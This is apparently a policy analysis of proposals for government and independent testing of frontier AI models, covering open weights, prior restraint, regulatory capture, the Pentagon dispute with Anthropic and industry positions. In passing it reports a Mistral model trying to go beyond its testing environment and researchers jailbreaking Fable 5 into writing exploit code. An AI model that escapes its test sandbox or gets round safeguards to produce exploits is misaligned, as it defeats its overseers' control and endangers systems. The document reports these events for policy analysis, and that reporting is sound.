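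California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with modified models in the most detail. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to further train a covered model would have become the developer of the result. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attacker in OpenAI's study, with a budget of less than $10 million, would fall below the threshold. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down the copies of a model under their control. This division of responsibility was sensible, although Meta objected that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers liable for other people's misuse.

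The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless they carry systemic risk. European Commission guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to California's threshold. News.at could not tell from Mistral's documents whether Mistral Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model. The model's licence requires companies to pay for a separate licence to offer it as a service, so it might not qualify as free and open-source.

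The American bills of 2026 mostly put off deciding how to treat modified open models. The American AI Security Act would have substantially modified versions reviewed again, which suits a company updating its own product, but the regulations would have to settle what happens when thousands of people modify a model they have downloaded.

The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Representative Nick LaLota on 1 October, does not address testing. It would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. A federal contractor could still use these models for other customers. Another House bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would promote American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source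 ecosystem it seeks* in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

Export controls could stop developers from publishing model weights, because posting weights online sends them abroad. In May 2024 four House members from both parties proposed removing the legal obstacles to controlling exports of open models, according to Al Arabiya's *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024). The bill didn't become law. China may act first, and may restrict Chinese open models more than any American law could. In October its commerce ministry published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, Ding and Anderson report. Tencent and Moonshot have since reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights.

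### The prior-restraint objection

Opponents of licensing argue that publishing a model's weights is speech, as publishing a scientific paper is, so the government may not demand a test first. They regard such a requirement as a prior restraint, which is a government order or licence that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

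The best precedent for opponents of mandatory testing of open-weight models concerns encryption. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to post encryption source code online. The panel treated the code as expression and the licence as an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* also compares AI to encryption, but as a policy argument, and recommends that officials regulate conduct rather than code.

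Supporters of required testing reply that people write source code partly for others to read, whereas nobody reads billions of weights, and that a testing law would regulate what the model can do, not any idea it expresses. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the government to regulate its function. That order followed a trial, however, whereas a testing law would delay publication before anyone had proved anything in court.

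Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. If they are, the design of the law will matter, because in a 1965 film censorship case the Supreme Court required a licensing body to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. Anthropic's draft fits those conditions best, since the government must persuade a judge. Gottheimer's bill has the short deadline but subjects the developer to the NSA's recommendations without a judge's approval. The Sanders-Casar bill would be the hardest to defend because its pause is indefinite.

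### What open-weight developers want

In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The July breach at Hugging Face supports their argument. When the company tried to investigate, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to Global Times. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells chips to nearly everyone who runs such models.

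The companies' request is compatible with a short test before release, but not one that every strong open model would fail. Meta, which signed the request, has become less committed to openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in general in 2024, but wrote a year later that the company would have to be careful about which ones it published.

Mistral has accepted testing in practice but rejected much of the argument for it. Its chief executive, Artur Mensch, dismissed American executives' warnings of an existential threat as self-serving. Yet Mistral told Reuters that its model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and said it had expected the attempt and stopped it.

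Start-ups worry more about losing access. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies called denying them foreign models "a tax on intelligence", according to the Atlantic Council. Some open-source advocates complain instead that published weights aren't open enough. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, argued that nobody can properly evaluate Mistral's models without documentation of their training data. The same documentation would show testers whether a developer had left hazardous biology out of the training data.

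Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish open models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Because testing would be a condition of a benefit and not a mandate, it should be easier to defend in court than a requirement to get a licence before publishing. Developers that didn't want the benefit, including every Chinese one, could still publish untested models.

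## Regulatory capture and political misuse

If strong open-weight models can't pass a required test, some of their users will switch to companies that sell closed models. Critics therefore suspect that the largest developers support testing rules to keep out rivals. People often confuse this fear with two others: that developers will weaken the rules while helping to write them, and that officials will use their power over releases against companies they dislike. Each fear needs its own remedy, because exempting small companies protects rivals but doesn't stop officials from abusing their power, and courts can stop that abuse but can't strengthen a weak test.

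### Keeping out rivals

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few companies that each stand to gain millions of dollars have good reason to lobby, while customers who each lose a few dollars hardly notice. Stigler thought industries especially want control over who may enter their market. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not approved a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

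Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. The theory is easy to overstate. Even an appreciative essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says his famous line claims too much. Governments have also imposed many rules over an industry's objections, including the phase-out of leaded petrol.

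A rule can favour large companies even if none of them lobbied for it, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Testing a model takes about as much work whether its developer is large or small. Suppose the evaluators' fees, and the staff and secure computers they need, cost a developer $5 million a year:

share of revenue = yearly testing bill ÷ yearly revenue

If testing cost $5 million, a developer with $100 million in revenue would spend 5 percent of its revenue on it, and one with $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent. If both made a profit of 10 percent of revenue before that expense, testing would take half of the smaller company's profit and 0.5 percent of the larger one's.

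The Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman of regulation burdening small firms more than large ones. Large drug companies bear the cost of the FDA's requirements more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. The banking example is weaker because the number of small American banks had already been falling for decades.

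For frontier models, testing is also a small part of a newcomer's costs. Testing that cost $5 million would add at most 5 percent to the computing cost of a model above SB 1047's $100 million threshold. A newcomer that can raise $100 million can probably raise $5 million more, so computing costs keep out far more rivals than testing would.

### The charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Two weeks earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

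Marc Andreessen, another venture investor, had made a similar charge against AI executives in 2023. He borrowed an economist's story about Sunday bans on alcohol sales, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers for profit. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also applies the story to AI and argues that such coalitions can benefit established companies as much as direct lobbying. But the Baptists may still be right, since a testing rule could both protect Anthropic's sales and prevent a catastrophe.

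Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), so venture investors were not united. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's customers included start-ups and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

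The exemption is a good reply on behalf of the smallest companies. It is less convincing for a company that has just crossed the line:

| Yearly revenue | Share taken by a $5 million bill, no exemption | Share with an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $490 million | 1.02% | 0% |
| $510 million | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The company at $510 million pays about 20 times the share of its sales that the giant pays, and $5 million more than a rival with $20 million less in sales. If it kept 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it would need $25 million in sales beyond the threshold to recover the $5 million. That would take a year for a company growing by 5 percent a year, which might prefer to stay below the threshold, but less than a month for a company that doubles every year.

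AI companies near the revenue threshold tend to be growing quickly. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, announced annualized revenue above $500 million in June 2025 and above $1 billion that November. California counts the previous calendar year's revenue, which also gives a growing company some months to prepare. The threshold therefore seems unlikely to keep many companies from growing.

The exemption weakens safety protections. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that would escape the heavier duties in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, however capable its model. Senator Mark Warner's July bill defines frontier models by what they can do, so Amodei's reply doesn't apply to it.

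Fees that rise with revenue would protect small companies without exempting dangerous models. At 0.05 percent of revenue, a developer with $100 million in revenue would pay $50,000, and one with $10 billion would pay $5 million. The FDA similarly waives the fee for a small company's first drug application.

### Weakening the rules from within

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call licensing "particularly susceptible to capture". They cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state will license health-care jobs. Their most instructive case concerns audits.

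New York City requires employers to get yearly bias audits of software that screens job applicants. Pymetrics, which sold such software, built an audit tool and hired a political strategy firm to campaign for the law. The firm found seven co-sponsors and recruited grassroots groups to vouch for the bill. Pymetrics also advertised an audit of its own product by a "neutral third party", although it had framed the auditors' questions itself. HireVue, another vendor, publicized a clean audit that outsiders could read only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

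New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software left employers to judge whether their software was covered. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues found that only 18 of the 391 employers they checked had posted an audit. The law created business for auditors and formal duties for employers, but it is unclear whether most of the other employers broke the law or were outside it. A frontier testing law could fail in the same way if developers decided for themselves whether a new model needed an outside test, as the EU's Code of Practice partly lets them do.

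Developers also have influence without lobbying, because they know the most about the tests. In June 2026 Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

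The industry needs such a scale, and a government with few experts could hardly write one alone. But the first criterion favours developers as a group. A jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do the same, so every new release by any company lowers the score of the next jailbreak. An outside body might have added a fixed limit. Such a bias can arise without bad faith, because engineers naturally write standards that fit their own products.

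Company money and staff can also contribute to regulatory capture. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to place technical staff alongside government evaluators and to give the evaluators significant computing power. This help could let CAISI test more models, but an agency with a $10 million budget may hesitate to offend a company that supplies its computing power.

Industry pressure has already affected Trump's executive order, which was reportedly postponed in May after Sacks and other technology leaders called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Anthropic's draft bill also raises the question of industry influence, since the company would be subject to the law it wrote. The bill's thresholds for harm are high enough that few findings would let the government act.

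A testing rule can be both costly and weak, as some opponents warn. An audit that requires hundreds of pages of documents but never examines the model without its safeguards would burden a small developer while reassuring the public without good reason.

### The Pentagon's label

Officials have used existing powers against an AI developer twice this year without a testing law. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models available for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March under two statutes. The label lets the government stop its contractors from using a company's products.

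Two courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under one statute to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", and found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

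The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that Congress passed the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly restricts its product. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. Meanwhile, the second label stays in force.

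Whether this was political punishment is therefore still in dispute. Even on the majority's view, a security law let officials penalize a company for the terms on which it would sell its product. A power to block releases would give officials much more leverage, because it would affect all of a company's customers, not only those with defence contracts.

### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

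The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

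Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the evidence look weak. The Amazon report was real, and DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, both of which count against the idea of a vendetta. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), a much broader aim than repairing a filter.

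The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The published commitments, which Anthropic says partly continue earlier work, include earlier government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Ten days before the directive, the administration had promised that early access would be voluntary, but a company whose main product is offline can't easily refuse.

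The American and British governments tested Fable 5 before launch, but that did not protect Anthropic either. A law could make a completed review more useful to a developer by letting officials stop a reviewed model only if they have new evidence of a danger above a stated threshold.

The June executive order gives officials a role in choosing which partners get a model early. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that this could lead to "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration", Tom's Hardware reports. He also considered the order "a step in the right direction", according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. His warning is harder to dismiss while the government keeps its testing framework secret, because a company can't show that officials treated it worse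 than its competitors.

### What the safeguards cost in speed

| Safeguard | Danger it limits most | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| A judge must order the suspension | Officials' misuse | Days for a temporary order, months for a full ruling |
| One agency has sole authority | Misuse by several agencies at once | None; it saves time |
| Published criteria | Officials' misuse and favours to incumbents | Months or years to write, little afterwards |
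| An independent board | Developers' influence and officials' misuse | A long start-up, then slower decisions |

Anthropic's draft requires a judge's order, which would force officials to show their evidence. In June, a letter without details would not have been enough. But courts can be slow. Anthropic waited about five months for its win in California and six for its loss in Washington, while the June suspension ended in 18 days. Judges also often defer to the government on national security. The appeals court mainly asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion, so a testing law would protect companies better if it required judges to assess the danger independently.

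Giving one agency sole authority stops officials from turning to a second department when the first refuses. Under Anthropic's draft, that agency would be the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls. The draft bars other agencies from suspending models, but this would probably not prevent another supply-chain label, because a label restricts contractors rather than suspending a model. Whether Commerce could still use export controls to avoid the judge would depend on the final wording.

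Published criteria help only if they are precise. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation. With standards that loose, a hostile official could choose the harsher reading and nobody could prove bad faith. Precise criteria take longer to write and can miss a danger nobody foresaw.

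An independent board could write the criteria and inspect the testers. Guha and colleagues suggest modeling it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal because the accounting profession had failed to police itself. Its five members set auditing standards and inspect audit firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Research has found that its inspections improved audits, although the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022.

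Such a board can still face political pressure. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the law protecting the accounting board's members from dismissal. Warner's September bill would place its AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, where a secretary could pressure it more easily.

An emergency leaves no time for a board to meet or a court to hold a full hearing. A law could let one agency immediately suspend a model for 14 days if it gave written reasons based on published criteria. Any extension would need a judge's approval. Under such a law, the June suspension would have ended on the 26th, only four days earlier than it did, unless a judge had extended it. But Anthropic would have known from the first evening what it had to fix, and any demand for wider "alignment" would have had to appear in the written reasons.

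## Where developers, advocates and the public stand

Every large American developer has agreed to some form of outside testing or auditing. OpenAI and Anthropic want Congress to require it, but they disagree about who could stop a release. OpenAI would leave that decision to the developer, while Anthropic would let a judge make it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have mostly relied on voluntary agreements. Most developers have not publicly accepted even a 14-day suspension with written reasons.

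### OpenAI

OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, opposed a state testing bill in 2024 and now supports a federal testing requirement that couldn't block a release. Six days after Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, he and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence would eventually need an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. OpenAI's lobbyists had been more cautious about actual legislation, and TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

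In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that Kwon hadn't criticized a single provision. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), the top AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and were asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. In May 2026, Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) paraphrased Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying that AI companies needed "light regs".

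Three weeks later OpenAI published its most detailed proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the proposal, Congress would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend fixes, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine areas such as internal use and security. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

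Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluations would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. OpenAI didn't say how anyone would decide that, so Congress could postpone the requirement indefinitely by keeping CAISI small. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that the requirement has real force only if CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release. It also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier labs. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, approved of the proposal because he thought testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified methods, would keep the requirement from becoming a licensing regime (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

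After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI became more willing to accept state laws. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 9 September 2026) called for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned and endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405 on independent auditors. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", although The Next Web says the company once fought it.

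OpenAI conceded little on testing with those endorsements, since SB 813 lets developers release models without an audit. Lehane still preferred that Congress, not the states, require technical assessments. He did propose one duty that would have applied in July, requiring developers to notify any organization whose systems their models had broken into during development or testing.

### Anthropic

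Anthropic has been more supportive of regulation than OpenAI, but it resisted some of the powers it now proposes. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators sharply limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he did not fully endorse it.

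In 2025 Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the proposed ten-year ban on state rules "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead (Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

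A year later Anthropic wanted more than transparency. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would require covered developers to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, test the developer's most capable models and publish a judgment on whether the company had assessed its risks correctly. To prevent developers from picking lenient evaluators, officials could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones.

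The framework also lists options for an agency to block a release. The agency could do so if the developer skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Penalties could include a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. Anthropic suggested that the agency might have to go to court and should not act on its own assessment of the risk.

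It is much easier to prove whether an evaluator had time and access than to prove that a catastrophe is coming, so this version would give the evaluator leverage. The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in the autumn appears to remove most of that leverage, because the government would have to persuade a judge that a large-scale harm was near. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

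The draft also departed from the framework on state laws. In June Anthropic had opposed any preemption unless Congress matched the strongest measures in the framework, yet the draft would override some state laws in exchange for less. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the company said the bill represented the framework's proposals. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, later conceded that the draft left some ideas out. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a lab can shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company's opening offer matters because lawmakers use it as an anchor. That seems right, since Congress rarely passes a stricter rule than the most willing company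 has requested.

OpenAI's proposal guarantees that the government tests a model before release but gives it no power to act on the result. Anthropic's proposal gives a court that power, although it doesn't guarantee that the test takes place.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI, with advice from a central standards body, rather than create a single new agency. It opposed SB 1047 the next year. Google has accepted outside evaluators through the EU's Code of Practice and its May 2026 agreement with CAISI, but neither lets the evaluators block a release.

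Meta has resisted the most. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU's Code, and started a political committee in September 2025 to fight state AI regulation. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord a year later and called the commitments "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

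In May 2023 Microsoft proposed the strictest rule of the six, which would have required licences for highly capable models and tests by internal and external experts before release. It has since signed the EU's Code and an agreement with CAISI, but did not sign the accord. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly backed SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it. xAI later signed only the safety chapter of the EU's Code, objecting that other parts would harm innovation.

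| Developer | Outside testing it accepts or proposes | Who could stop a release | Record on bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI tests before release; yearly private audits; periodic technical assessments | The developer | Opposed SB 1047; endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| Anthropic | Regular reviews of models and safeguards by private evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Qualified support for SB 1047; endorsed SB 53 |
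| Google | Voluntary CAISI tests; EU Code evaluators; an accord auditor | The developer, subject to EU enforcement | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | An accord auditor | The developer, subject to EU enforcement | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Microsoft | Voluntary CAISI tests; EU Code evaluators | The developer, subject to EU enforcement; a licensing body under its 2023 proposal | Proposed federal licensing in 2023 |
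| xAI | Voluntary CAISI tests; EU Code evaluators; an accord auditor | The developer, subject to EU enforcement | Musk backed SB 1047 |

### The White House accord

Trump and six company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

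Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The auditor would examine the company's controls, but the companies did not promise in the accord to test for dangerous capabilities before each release. An auditor who found serious faults could only report them.

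The accord also does not name a government-appointed auditor or a common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The board committees could give safety staff a way to bypass a chief executive who wants to release early, but their independence will vary. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

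The signatories promised in December to hire auditors by the end of the month, which suggests that some hadn't yet done so. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already made a separate promise, have made the most visible progress.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would allow this. Both said that evaluators should control their own findings. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the two companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Within days, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

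The companies also discussed having their staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of evaluators.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but its parent company has more to lose from a damaging report than an evaluator that takes no payment.

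METR's arrangement with Anthropic addresses that criticism better. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's six resident researchers as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

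OpenAI announced its own agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and Mowshowitz describes the terms. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It can publish a finding based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Transluce, an AI research group, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and a longer study is planned for early 2027. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

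The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, and none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved in METR's review of the July breach, called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, which is plausible because the accord asked for much less than Altman had promised.

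### Advocates of stricter rules

The broadest statement from advocates is the letter that 20 organizations sent to Senate leaders on 16 September. ARI and its co-signatories asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and federal minimum rules that states could exceed. The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so support isn't limited to one party. They didn't ask for officials to approve each model before release, as regulators do with drugs, though the standards they want could include that.

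The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose founder, Miles Brundage, was the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, also wants compulsory audits. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a business group, goes further and wants compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Other advocates think testing is too weak a response. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. If the chance of disaster is as high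 as he fears, a test that catches most dangerous models would still leave too much risk. But a halt would need some way to decide when development could resume, probably through tests. The Future of Life Institute has supported both approaches. It signed the September letter, and a year earlier it organized a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be built safely.

Other critics worry that testing rules distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on an AI bill of rights in the Biden White House, sees the White House, OpenAI and Congress converging on "a narrow vision of AI regulation focused on national security and frontier model safety", according to Puresource News. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warned in 2023 that audits could entrench the industry's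 power and draw attention away from structural remedies.

Congress has limited time, and lawmakers could pass a narrow safety law and consider AI dealt with. That risk would be greater if the law also overrode state rules on hiring or consumer protection, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. But the July breach was a present harm, and groups that mostly work on everyday harms, such as Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, signed the September letter.

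### Opponents

The best-funded opposition comes from investors. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, and his donations seem at odds with OpenAI's endorsements. One of the network's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

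Trade groups including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed California's SB 1047, arguing mainly that it would burden smaller developers and push innovation out of the state. Critics close to the White House say the largest companies want rules that protect their dominance.

Free-market institutes differ more in their views. The American Enterprise Institute accepts disclosure laws as a starting point, and Cato's Juan Londoño welcomed Trump's voluntary order with reservations. Ball goes further and accepts government testing if it can't turn into licensing. These critics object mainly to officials being able to use testing to withhold permission to release a model, and few oppose testing itself. OpenAI's proposal meets their main objection.

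### What the polls measure

In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", but respondents weren't choosing between kinds of regulation. AP's article doesn't give the full question or the number of people polled.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 72 percent thought independent experts should carry out safety tests. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

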